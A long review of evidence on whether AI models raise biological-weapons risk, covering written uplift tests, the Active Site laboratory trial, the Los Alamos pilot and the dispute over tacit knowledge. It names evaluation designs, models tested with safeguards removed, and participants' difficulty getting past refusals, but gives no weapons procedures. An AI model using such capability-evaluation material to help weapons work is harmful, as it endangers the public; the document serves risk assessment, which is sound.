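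Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier creates a false sense of security, because people can put into words much of what makes a technical project succeed, and models can pass it on. But their evidence about models comes from conversations with three of them. These conversations show what a model can explain, but they didn't test whether a listener could then do the work.

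In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, a SecureBio essay published in October 2026, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak rank laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. Basic manual techniques take days under supervision or weeks alone, while learning to diagnose a failure that no document covers takes years. They argue that only this expert judgement is a serious barrier for novices, and that critics have confused it with the basics.

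Much of the evidence cited to show that people can pick up basic laboratory skills comes from degree courses, school competitions and amateur laboratories, none of which depends on AI. If that evidence is right, basic skills protect the public less than people hope, but people can learn them without a model, which complicates the case for restricting models. A model would matter more for expert judgement, where models already do well on written tests. The trial by Hong and colleagues also suggests that the basic skills are harder to combine than to learn one at a time. Only about 6% of participants completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks in eight weeks, with or without models.

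### The sceptical case in 2024, and the evidence since

Much of this debate began with a one-hour classroom exercise on chatbots and pandemics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023. In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) acknowledged the exercise's limits. It was qualitative, with no detailed records and no replication beyond three groups of three or four people. The students had already heard experts talk about deliberate pandemics, so they knew better than most people what to ask. They could also use search engines on their own devices, so some of what they learned may not have come from the chatbots. Soice and colleagues also accepted that chatbots could not yet guide non-experts through reliably causing a pandemic.

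Researchers soon added the internet-only group that the exercise had lacked. RAND (2024), a research institute, compared attack plans written with and without language models. Its results suggested that the models did not substantially increase the risks of attack planning. ITIF made the stronger claim that this work showed models did not increase the risk of an attack at all. OpenAI's comparison, with 100 participants, also found no statistically significant difference.

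Peppin and colleagues reviewed this evidence in December 2024, and their paper states the sceptical position of that time well. They found four studies of whether language models help people gather information and plan an attack. Three were the classroom exercise and the RAND and OpenAI trials. In the fourth, Anthropic reported "minor uplift" but did not make clear whether chance could explain it. The reviewers concluded that the models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk beyond what the internet already allowed. They also found no study that connected better information to the later stages of an attack, and asked researchers to examine the whole chain from intention to release.

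The lead author and several others worked for Cohere and Mistral, which develop language models, while most of the rest were at universities or the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation. The paper is more cautious than its critics might expect, as it describes the research as immature and leaves open that future models could be different. It also cites the NSCEB staff paper as support, although that paper relied partly on RAND's study. ITIF had cited RAND, OpenAI and NSCEB. Much of the sceptics' evidence in 2024 therefore came from the same two trials and was less independent than it seemed. Neither trial could rule out a modest effect. When the review appeared at a conference in June 2025, it still covered the same four studies.

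Newer results have weakened its conclusion about information and planning. In trials that Anthropic described in 2025, people with access to its Claude 4 models wrote much higher-scoring plans, with far fewer critical failures, than people with only the internet. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology predicted that AI would not match top virology teams at troubleshooting until after 2030, but tests showed that it already had. However, the Amazon-led trial in 2026 found no material uplift for biological plans.

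The reviewers' point about the later stages of an attack has held up better. The one large laboratory trial so far found no significant difference between people with and without models in how many completed the work, although those with models tended to get further through the steps. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it can't show what effect newer ones would have.

Righetti (2024), in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, observed that a sceptic can always ask for a harder test. If a model passes a quiz, the answers may have been on Google. If the answers can't be looked up, the sceptic can reply that knowing facts is not the same as fixing a failed experiment. If the model can do that too, a beginner may not know what to ask it. And if beginners succeed in a real laboratory, perhaps the organism was too easy or the equipment too good. Each objection is reasonable, but together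 they let a sceptic accept a failed test as evidence that a model is probably safe without ever accepting a passed test as proof that it is dangerous. Righetti therefore wanted experts and decision-makers to agree in advance on a test hard enough to settle the matter, such as a large laboratory trial with an internet-only comparison group. At the time, models scored well below PhD researchers on one test of troubleshooting. Within a year, a model had beaten most of the specialists on another.

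### If people succeed just as often without a model

Such a trial might find that both groups usually succeed. A reader of Righetti's essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence raised this possibility and called it bad news of another kind. The model would not change the outcome, so adding safeguards to it would probably not reduce the risk. But the danger would be real, because people could already do the work with the internet alone.

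A finding of "no difference between the groups" can therefore be reassuring or alarming, depending on how many people succeed. It is fairly reassuring if about 6% do, as in the trial by Hong and colleagues, but would be alarming if 80% did. Anthropic's 2024 pilot came closer to the alarming case. Participants tried basic laboratory techniques, some with a model and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the internet-only group. The company took this as a hint that the need for tacit knowledge is less of a barrier than many people think. This is weak evidence, because the pilot had only eight participants and the tasks were simple.

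If determined people could already find and understand all they need in public sources, the world would be dangerous, because only a shortage of skill, materials and intent would keep them from carrying out an attack. Restricting models would then inconvenience students and scientists and prevent few attacks, unless something else also made the public information harder to find or use.

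## Written tests against an internet-only group

Researchers can measure how well people do with public sources alone by giving two groups the same written task and letting only one group use a model. Most trials of AI and pathogens have used this design because a written test is cheaper than a laboratory trial and nobody has to handle anything dangerous.

### How a written study works

The participants may be novices, students or trained biologists. Researchers usually assign them to the two groups at random, so that the groups start with about the same ability. The task may be a set of questions with fixed answers, a programming problem or a long plan. The internet-only group can use search engines, scientific papers, databases and anything its members already know. The other group can use all of these and one or more AI models.

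Search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, so keeping AI out of the internet-only group takes some care. Zhang and colleagues told participants to use a search setting that hides the summaries. They also logged requests to the models on their own platform, but they acknowledge that a participant could have used a chatbot elsewhere. That would raise the internet-only group's scores and make the models' contribution look smaller than it was.

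Questions with fixed answers are easy to mark. For plans, experts award points using a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain, and the researchers don't tell them who had a model. The experts may still guess. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, people with models wrote longer responses and more often used step-by-step lists. Length can also affect the score. Someone using only the internet may find a detail but not bother to write it down, whereas a model tends to include everything.

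### The first comparisons

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study with 100 participants of GPT-4, the company's leading model at the time. Half the participants were biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI gave GPT-4 to a random half of each group. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote five research tasks, one for each stage of an attack from idea to release. Each task was about a different biological agent, so that nobody would learn how to carry out one attack from start to finish.

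Participants worked alone under supervision for up to five hours, and the median participant finished in about three. Experts scored the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used GPT-4. Participants who missed an early step got no credit for the more advanced steps that depended on it, because a real attempt would have failed at the missed step.

With GPT-4, the biologists scored an average of 0.88 points higher for accuracy and the students 0.25 points higher. On almost every task, more people reached 8 out of 10, the level OpenAI had chosen for increased concern, with GPT-4 than without it. However, none of these differences was statistically significant, and GPT-4 didn't save time.

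With so few participants, OpenAI could have detected only a very large effect. The biologists' larger gain is also hard to interpret, because they had a special version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions. They may have gained more because they knew more biology or because their model answered those questions. Neither this version nor the one the other participants used could search the web. As for the baseline, OpenAI found from the search records that participants had less trouble finding detailed technical papers than it had expected.

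RAND's planning exercise, published the same month, also found no significant difference. OpenAI noted that RAND used teams instead of individuals and gave them much longer. It suggested that its larger sample and unrestricted model might explain why it found a small gain and RAND did not. Both studies tested models from 2023, so they provide little evidence about the models of 2026.

### Longer trials at Anthropic

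By 2025, Anthropic was giving people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. Biodefence experts scored the plans, and the group with Claude 4 models did much better. These results contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. But Zhang and colleagues note that earlier trials like these were extremely small, with perhaps 8 to 10 participants.

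Ho and Berg, of the research group Epoch AI, found Anthropic's threshold hard to interpret. The company put the internet-only group's performance at 25% and said that five times this would indicate significant additional risk. Five times 25% is 125%, which nobody could reach if 100% were the top score. Anthropic had not published the rubric or the range of possible scores, so outsiders could not tell whether the threshold was unreachable or the scale went above 100%. Any threshold set as a multiple of the baseline has a similar problem, because the better people do with the internet alone, the smaller the largest possible ratio becomes.

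Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners, reports a trial with a more specialised task. Biologists with doctorates but no background in biological weapons or defence had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory procedure in virology. Scientists had already published how to do the work, but it is difficult even for experts. The rubric had 96 points and listed 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

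The 12 participants with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better procedures than the six with only the internet, but still averaged 4.3 critical failures. Nobody wrote a complete procedure. Anthropic had decided beforehand to treat an average below 1.8 as notable.

The groups were small enough for chance to affect the results considerably. Ten people using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, more than the 5.6 averaged by ten people who used the older Opus 4.5 in a previous trial. The earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may have helped, or the difference may have been luck. The internet-only baseline is equally unreliable because it comes from six people.

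Anthropic also had Mythos Preview attempt the task five times without a human partner. It averaged 4.0 critical failures, so the biologists seem to have added little to the model's performance.

### When participants estimate their own baseline

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, does not list the virology trial among its evaluations. By then, Anthropic was treating its leading models as able to help people with basic technical training produce known weapons. The company says it may spend less time assessing whether a model has crossed a threshold once the matching safeguards are in place.

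The September card describes an exercise in which biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, used the model to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes similar judgements from the November card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Thirteen of the 16 participants in one research exercise, and 14 of the 16 in another, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days. The estimate had been 8.4 days for reports written with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5.

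Such answers come from people who had the model and are guessing how they would have done without it, and users do not always judge well how a model helped them. Participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues most often rated explanations of concepts as the most useful help, and only 12% chose error detection. Yet the researchers' analysis suggested that correcting major errors raised scores more than explaining concepts did. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic felt that it helped most in areas they knew least about. One warned that this impression might arise partly because people miss mistakes outside their own field.

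### Novices on eight sets of tasks

Zhang and colleagues measured an internet-only baseline over a much wider range of tasks than Anthropic's trials. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, in two cohorts. The first had ten people, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, who answered written questions over two months. They alternated between using only the internet and using models as well, so the researchers could compare each person's results under both conditions. The second had 47 people with a science or engineering background who could program. Each usually did one long task, either with models or without.

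The study had eight sets of tasks. Participants had up to an hour and a half for most of the written questions and up to 13 hours for the longest task. Those with AI models could choose among several leading ones from the first half of 2025 and compare the models' answers. Every 30 minutes, participants in both groups recorded their best answer so far and how confident they were in it.

Overall, the odds of a right answer were 4.16 times as high for novices with models as for novices without them (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so this is not quite the same as getting four times as many answers right. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, or roughly three and a half times as high.

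The size of the gap depended heavily on the task, as these scores from the study show:

| Type of task | Novices with only the internet | Novices with models | Experts with only the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting in virology | 5% | 28% | 22% |
| Practical questions about human pathogens | 10% | 41% | 31% |
| A programming task | 17% | 78% | not tested |
| A long virology task, with the key paper supplied | 58% | 53% | not tested |

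Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. The exception was a test of general molecular biology, where the experts got 33% and the novices 25%. The comparison is a little unfair to the experts, who had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and might have done better with an hour and a half.

Novices with only the internet seem to have gained little from more time. Their scores stayed much the same from one checkpoint to the next, while the scores of those with models rose on most task sets. This is evidence that models do more than save a patient reader time. But participants could stop once they felt they were making no progress, and most of those answering the written questions were hourly staff who got no bonus for right answers. A more motivated person might have kept searching for weeks.

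The models often did better alone than with a novice. On the molecular biology test, the best model working alone scored 49%, almost twice as much as novices with models. On a broader set of questions about biology research, it scored 61% and the novices 42%. About half of the participants with models expressed uncertainty when the models gave different answers, and the researchers think some relied on the models too little. More skilful or trusting users might therefore have gained more.

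People with models were also far too confident. When they reported 100% confidence, they scored about 45% on average, compared with about 35% for equally confident people without models. The models made confidence a somewhat better guide to accuracy, but novices still could not tell which answers to trust.

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. They based this on an automated reading of what participants wrote, so the figure includes anyone who had trouble and didn't mention it. The same reading flagged model refusals in the comments of 22% of the internet-only group, who were not supposed to be using a model, which suggests it was not very accurate.

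### How the materials changed the baseline

The long virology task was the only one of the eight task sets on which models gave no advantage. Both groups received the key published paper and had two hours to study it before they began. The internet-only group scored 58% and the group with models scored 53%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suspect that supplying the paper made the task a test of reading rather than of finding literature.

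If they are right, much of what models add on such tasks is help finding the right source, which a knowledgeable colleague or a good reading list could also provide. The result also suggests that people with a scientific background can work through a fair amount of a difficult paper without AI, though these participants were programmers and engineers rather than members of the general public. But only about 15 people did the task, so the test could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the models.

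Two other sets had a different flaw, because some of their questions could be found online. A few participants came across the full text of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many fields, and from LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology research. The researchers asked participants not to look at the answers and trusted them to comply. They also stopped collecting results for Humanity's Last Exam early.

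If anyone did look, the scores would partly measure whether they had found the answer key. This matters most for Humanity's Last Exam, where novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that people and models work well together on more open-ended questions. But this was the only clear case of novices improving on the best model, and it came from a set of just 18 questions that had the worst leak.

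### Questions that a search engine cannot answer

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test was meant to avoid this problem by using questions whose answers nobody could look up. Each question describes a practical laboratory problem, often with an image, and lists several statements about it. The person or model has to pick out all the correct ones. Many questions were written to draw on tacit knowledge.

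The scores look low partly because the marking is strict. Zhang and colleagues used a version in which each question had four to ten statements, and an answer counted as correct only if the whole selection was right. Blind guessing would succeed about once in 16 attempts with four statements and about once in 1,000 with ten. The 5% scored by novices with only the internet may therefore be little better than guesswork.

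Models have continued to improve on the test. Experts averaged 22%, and novices using early 2025 models scored 28%. Claude Mythos 5.1 alone scored 58%, according to Anthropic's September card.

When experts choose questions because the internet doesn't answer them, a model gets no credit for what a search engine could do, but an internet-only group is also bound to score low. The test can therefore show how much a model adds where public sources run out, but not how often someone attempting a whole project would reach that point. If a good search could solve most of the obstacles, the average uplift over the project would be much smaller than the test suggests. But if one unsearchable problem were enough to stop nearly everyone, the test would be measuring the help that mattered most.

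Written studies may disagree partly because they set different tasks. Gupta and colleagues found no material uplift for biological attack plans, whereas Zhang and colleagues found a large uplift on difficult questions with definite answers. But the studies also differed in their models, participants and rules for counting a difference, which could also explain the disagreement.

### What a high score says about real risk

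Ho and Berg examined the biological tests that eight AI companies reported up to June 2025. Automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Outsiders can see sample questions from these sets and compare models over time, which most of the companies' other tests don't allow. But models had reached or passed expert level on most of these sets, and it was hard to say what that meant for the risk of an attack.

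Ho and Berg considered the Virology Capabilities Test the most informative of the three question sets that companies used most often. Another, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, reminded them of a science quiz. It was built mainly to help developers remove dangerous knowledge from models, not to measure practical ability. Some questions in the third, LAB-Bench, require a model to find an error inserted into a published laboratory procedure. Ho and Berg point out that a person in real life could read the correct version. A model can therefore score well on these questions without giving people anything they lacked.

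In their view, a low score on such tests is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous. The model may be able to help someone carry out an attack, or the questions may leave out whatever makes real work difficult. In 2023, many models had reassuringly low scores. The leading models of 2026 do not, so their results can no longer show that they are safe or prove that they are dangerous.

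Anthropic has reached a similar view of one of its automated tests, which asks a model to produce a biological design. According to the September card, the scoring can reject designs that might work and accept some that would not. The company plans to drop the test.

Ho and Berg also criticise companies for how much they withhold. Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed rubric for a weapons plan could help an attacker. But companies also leave out harmless facts, such as the range of possible scores. They have a reason to test lightly or report less than they find, since evidence of danger could oblige them to add safeguards that inconvenience customers. Ho and Berg therefore suggest that people might trust outside testers more, such as government institutes and RAND. However, those testers often can't use a new model before its release.

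They concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. But they thought Anthropic had been largely right to strengthen its safeguards in 2025, because the tests could not rule out the danger either. More written questions would not settle the matter because, as Anthropic notes of its virology trial, someone with a flawless written procedure would still have much left to do in the laboratory.

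## Laboratory trials against an internet-only group

The largest test of whether a model helps people with that laboratory work ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The research non-profit Active Site organised it, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. The trial closely resembles the one Righetti called for in 2024, and Righetti was one of the paper's senior authors.

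### Eight weeks without a teacher

Active Site recruited 153 people from the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject, so they were better prepared than the general public. They could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions and were paid by the hour.

An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had already taken the same four-hour course on using language models. The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The internet-only group used laptops on which staff had blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search results. Nobody in either group could email an expert, post a question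 on a forum or study at home.

There were five tasks. Everyone started with pipetting (measuring tiny volumes of liquid accurately). The three core tasks were cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and producing a harmless virus. The last task was to measure how much of a genetic molecule a sample contained. These tasks stand in for skills someone would need to make a dangerous virus, but the researchers chose materials that do not cause disease.

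Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method, learn to use the equipment and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. Couriers mixed the samples from the two groups before passing them on, so the scientists who scored them did not know which participants had used a model.

### What the two groups achieved

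The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, because failing any one of them would stop a real attempt. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet-only group completed all three.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
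| Measuring a genetic molecule | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. For the three core tasks together, the P value was 0.759, which means that if models made no difference, chance alone would give the AI group a result at least this good about three times in four.

The difference in cell culture came closest to significance, with a P value of 0.059 against the usual cut-off of 0.05. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without, a significant difference. But this was one of several comparisons, and the more comparisons researchers make, the more likely it is that one will appear significant by chance. Hong and colleagues did not adjust for this because, they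 said, each task tested a separate skill.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no effect"

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, so two more successes in the AI group would have raised its rate to 7.8%, above the internet-only group's. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

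Active Site planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet-only group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, a gap that about 150 people would have been enough to detect. Far fewer succeeded, and at the internet-only group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

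Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which used the results on each task to inform the estimates for the others and accounted for differences in participants' ability. They estimated that AI made people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helped at all was about 85%. For the core tasks alone, they estimated that people were 1.32 times as likely to succeed with AI.

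The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. The increase it suggests is also small in absolute terms. Multiplying the internet-only group's 6.6% by 1.32 gives 8.7%, an increase of about two successes per hundred people who try.

Individual steps provide more information than whole tasks because more people complete them. The researchers divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all except the final step of molecular cloning. These 21 results are not independent evidence, because someone who fails an early step never reaches the later ones. An early lead in a task therefore tends to persist. A separate analysis allowed for this by considering only how far each person got. It estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people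 get further.

Eight weeks was too short to show whether people with more time would go on to finish, or whether nearly everyone would get stuck at the same late step. Getting further matters much less in the second case.

### What the forecasters expected

Parry and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) to forecast the results. Hong and colleagues report a forecast that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet-only group would complete the core tasks.

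Both forecasts were too high, but the one for the group with models was much further off. If the true success rate with models had been 27%, about 21 of the 77 people would have been expected to succeed. Only four did, and a shortfall that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. At a true rate of 12%, about nine people in the internet-only group would have been expected to succeed. Five did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial was too small to show whether models helped a little or not at all, but it is strong evidence against the large jump that the forecasters expected, at least for novices using mid-2025 models under these conditions.

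The low success rate without models gives specialists a baseline for judging what a larger uplift would mean if a later trial finds one. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems and employs Righetti, says that specialists had disagreed sharply about how much novices could do unaided. It also reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

### A task that was too easy

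An earlier pilot had the opposite problem. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Participants tried to get bacteria to make a particular protein, a common three-day exercise. Five had the internet and OpenAI's model o1, and five had only the internet. Anyone whose first attempt failed could try once more.

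Three people with the model and one without finished on the first attempt. After two attempts, four people with the model and three without had finished. A chemical test then found the protein in samples from three people with the model and two without.

If the model made no difference, groups this small would still show a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favour about one time in four. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the internet-only group had access to expert help as well as the internet. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the task was too easy. They recommended choosing one that few or no people can complete without AI, because a model cannot raise the success rate much when most people succeed without it.

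A good task has to be nearly impossible with the internet alone but manageable with a model, and researchers cannot be sure a task qualifies until they have run the trial. Hardly anyone completed the core tasks in Active Site's trial, with or without AI. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest dividing the work into segments that everyone attempts, even those who failed the previous one. This would also make results on individual steps easier to interpret, because an early failure would no longer count against someone at every later step.

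They go further and argue that formal tests of significance make little sense for such studies, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation. They would rather have observers record in detail how people use a model and where they go wrong. In an early version of the study, observers noticed that a version of ChatGPT that could see and hear kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. A count of successes would not have revealed this. The text-based o1 seemed to solve the problem, though its long answers slowed people down. But while detailed notes on five people may explain how a model helped or hindered them, they can't show whether it would raise the success rate of the next hundred.

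### What the trial left out

Active Site's trial was easier than a real attempt in several ways. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory, so they did not have to obtain materials or set anything up, and the cloning task was simpler than most real cloning work. They also did the tasks separately, whereas in one continuous procedure a flaw in the product of one stage could ruin the next. Hong and colleagues caution that their results do not show that participants could set up a working laboratory or complete a whole project alone.

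In other ways the trial was harder. The sessions totaled 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work. A determined person outside the trial could spend much longer, read in the evenings and ask a friend for advice.

The AI group may also have used the models poorly. Forty per cent never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose the problem. METR points out that any such trial tests the user's skill as well as the model, and that many participants may be slow to learn to use AI well. It also notes that other developers may need months to build tools that make a new model more useful. However, participants who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, so heavier use alone might not have helped.

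It is hard to say whether these differences made the models look more or less useful than they really would be. Planning a laboratory, for example, is mostly research and organisation, and a model might help more with that than with handling cells. The trial also did not measure how much a model would help trained scientists.

### Bad choices or unskilled hands

One explanation for the AI group's poor results was that text cannot teach manual skills. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested this explanation by reading participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models.

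The researchers focused on molecular cloning. Before starting the hands-on work, participants had to decide which pieces of DNA to combine and which method to use. They could do this entirely on a computer, so a good model should have been able to help.

In the AI group, 60 people requested materials for this task, and the original scoring counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Twelve people then produced the right result. On these figures, the success rate for the hands-on work was 12 out of 56, or 21%, so inexperience at the bench looks like the main obstacle.

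The original scoring counted a request as correct if it included the right pieces, even when it also included wrong ones. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 people used a combination in their final attempt that could not work, and another four used the right combination but the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, whose approach could have worked, 12 (41%) succeeded.

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had chosen an approach that could not have worked, and 17 had chosen a workable one but failed at the bench. Nobody knows how the 31 would have done with a sound plan, so Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the hands-on success rate could be as high as 41%. People who plan carefully may also work carefully, in which case the rate for everyone else would have been lower.

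If all 60 had chosen correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task, or roughly a third of the AI group instead of 16%. Better advice could therefore have at most doubled the success rate at cloning. It would have helped less with the core tasks as a whole, because most participants also failed to produce the virus.

These counts undermine the claim that manual skill was the main barrier, at least for cloning. Manual skill was still a serious barrier, since more than half of the people with a workable plan failed. The counts cover only the AI group, but the internet-only group did about as well at cloning, so some people evidently found the right approach without a model.

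Better models can correct bad advice much more easily than they can make up for poor manual skills, so the reason for the failures matters. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models of mid-2025 made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The older models also did much worse with poorly written questions, which novices are especially likely to ask. The team therefore thinks that a new trial with more advanced models could find greater uplift. These findings concern the quality of the advice, and only another laboratory trial can show how much more novices would achieve with better advice.

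### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Specialists were arguing about the importance of tacit knowledge long before this reanalysis. In *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, Olvera argues that people learn laboratory skills from hands-on mentorship and that reading the entire internet is no substitute. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the Los Alamos pilot by a writer with early training in laboratory biology, argues that the main obstacle is often a lack of skill rather than a lack of knowledge. Correct instructions can fail because a novice does not know which setting to use, how to recover from a small mistake or when to stop reading and start working.

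Revill and Jefferson agree that people who worry about bioterrorism often overlook tacit knowledge, but they argue that information and communications technology has already worn away parts of it. On that view, language models continue a change that the internet began.

Jia and colleagues regard only expert judgement as a serious barrier, and they argue that the simplest route to causing harm does not require it. In their view, basic laboratory skills are enough, novices can learn them quickly, and many procedures tolerate a fair amount of error. As evidence that these skills are common, they cite the about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American institutions awarded in 2022, and the about 7,500 students a year who enter an international competition to engineer living things. However, most of those students had teachers, so the figures are weak evidence of how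 quickly a person could learn alone.

Active Site's trial did test people learning alone, and its results for the simpler tasks support Jia and colleagues. Without a teacher or an AI model, 78% of the internet-only group met the pipetting target and 55% succeeded at cell culture. Hong and colleagues note that many people had expected novices to find cell culture hard, because it depends on keeping everything sterile and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Scientists traditionally learn both skills from a mentor.

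Videos may have substituted for a mentor. Both groups found them more helpful than any single model, which Hong and colleagues suggest may be because demonstrations convey these skills better than text. If so, public sources already teach some of the knowledge that people call tacit. This weakens the case for relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier, but it also leaves a text-based model with less to add.

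The harder tasks give more support to those who emphasise skill. Only 12% of the internet-only group and 18% of the AI group produced the virus. But the reanalysis shows how easily an observer can mistake a bad plan for a lack of skill, so some failures at the harder tasks may also have come from bad plans. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, two months before the reanalysis, calls the evidence on laboratory uplift mixed and suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

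### Keeping up with new models

Companies released four new leading models while Active Site's trial was running, and the results came out six months after the trial ended. METR says a team of four worked on the trial for over a year, whereas AI companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Running a laboratory trial for every model is therefore impractical.

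METR proposes running large trials separately from releases, perhaps twice a year. Companies would still use quick written tests for each new model, and the trials would show how well those tests predict what people can do in a laboratory. If a trial found a problem, the company could strengthen the safeguards on a model already in use. METR acknowledges that this works only if a few months of higher risk are tolerable and the company can at least partly reverse the release, which it cannot do with an open-weight model.

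METR considers money a smaller obstacle to such trials than finding people who can run them well. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, compared with METR's estimates of $0.4 million for creating the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Once a team has recruited participants, adding another model costs little. METR also advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because reliable filters take months to build.

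The AI company Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials of this kind for more capable models, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). For Beam, it tested only whether novices could write a plan. Active Site intends to repeat its own trial as models improve, and suggests extending the method to people with more training, such as doctoral students.

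## How the baseline differs for novices, trained scientists and states

Doctoral students would start such a trial from a much higher baseline than Active Site's novices did, because they can get more out of the same published papers. A novice may be unable to follow a technical paper, a trained scientist may need only one detail from it, and a state may employ the person who wrote it. The marginal risk from an AI model therefore differs for each kind of user.

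### What each user has and lacks

Novices often can't find, understand or judge the published facts they need, and they lack practice, a laboratory and colleagues who would notice a mistake. A model can help them understand what they read and can check a plan, but trials have so far shown a clear benefit only in written work. A novice's chance of carrying out a whole attack is so near zero that even a large relative increase may add very little risk per person.

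Trained scientists can read and judge the literature in their own field and carry out much of what it describes, and they usually have equipment and someone to ask. They are more likely to lack something specific, such as a technique from a neighbouring field, the reason an experiment keeps failing, or time. The virologist who led Aum Shinrikyo's biological work may have been in this position.

Anthropic asked more than a dozen specialists to work through attack scenarios with Claude Mythos Preview and rate how much it added, from 0 to 4. A score of 0 meant nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, 2 meant specific information that would save an expert meaningful time, 3 meant help like that of a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 meant insight that few experts in the world could provide. The median score was 2. Only two of the biology experts gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4. The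 specialists particularly valued how the model could condense weeks of reading across several disciplines into one session.

Anthropic paid more attention to these ratings than to how workable the resulting plans were, because it assumes that experts could devise a credible plan without the model. An expert's baseline is therefore already high, and the model mostly saves time. Saving time adds to the risk only if the expert would otherwise have given up, been caught or never started.

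State programmes depend least on public information, since they can hire specialists, build laboratories and do secret research. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a 2026 assessment by US intelligence agencies that several states probably still have offensive biological and chemical programmes. It warns that leading models could speed up these programmes.

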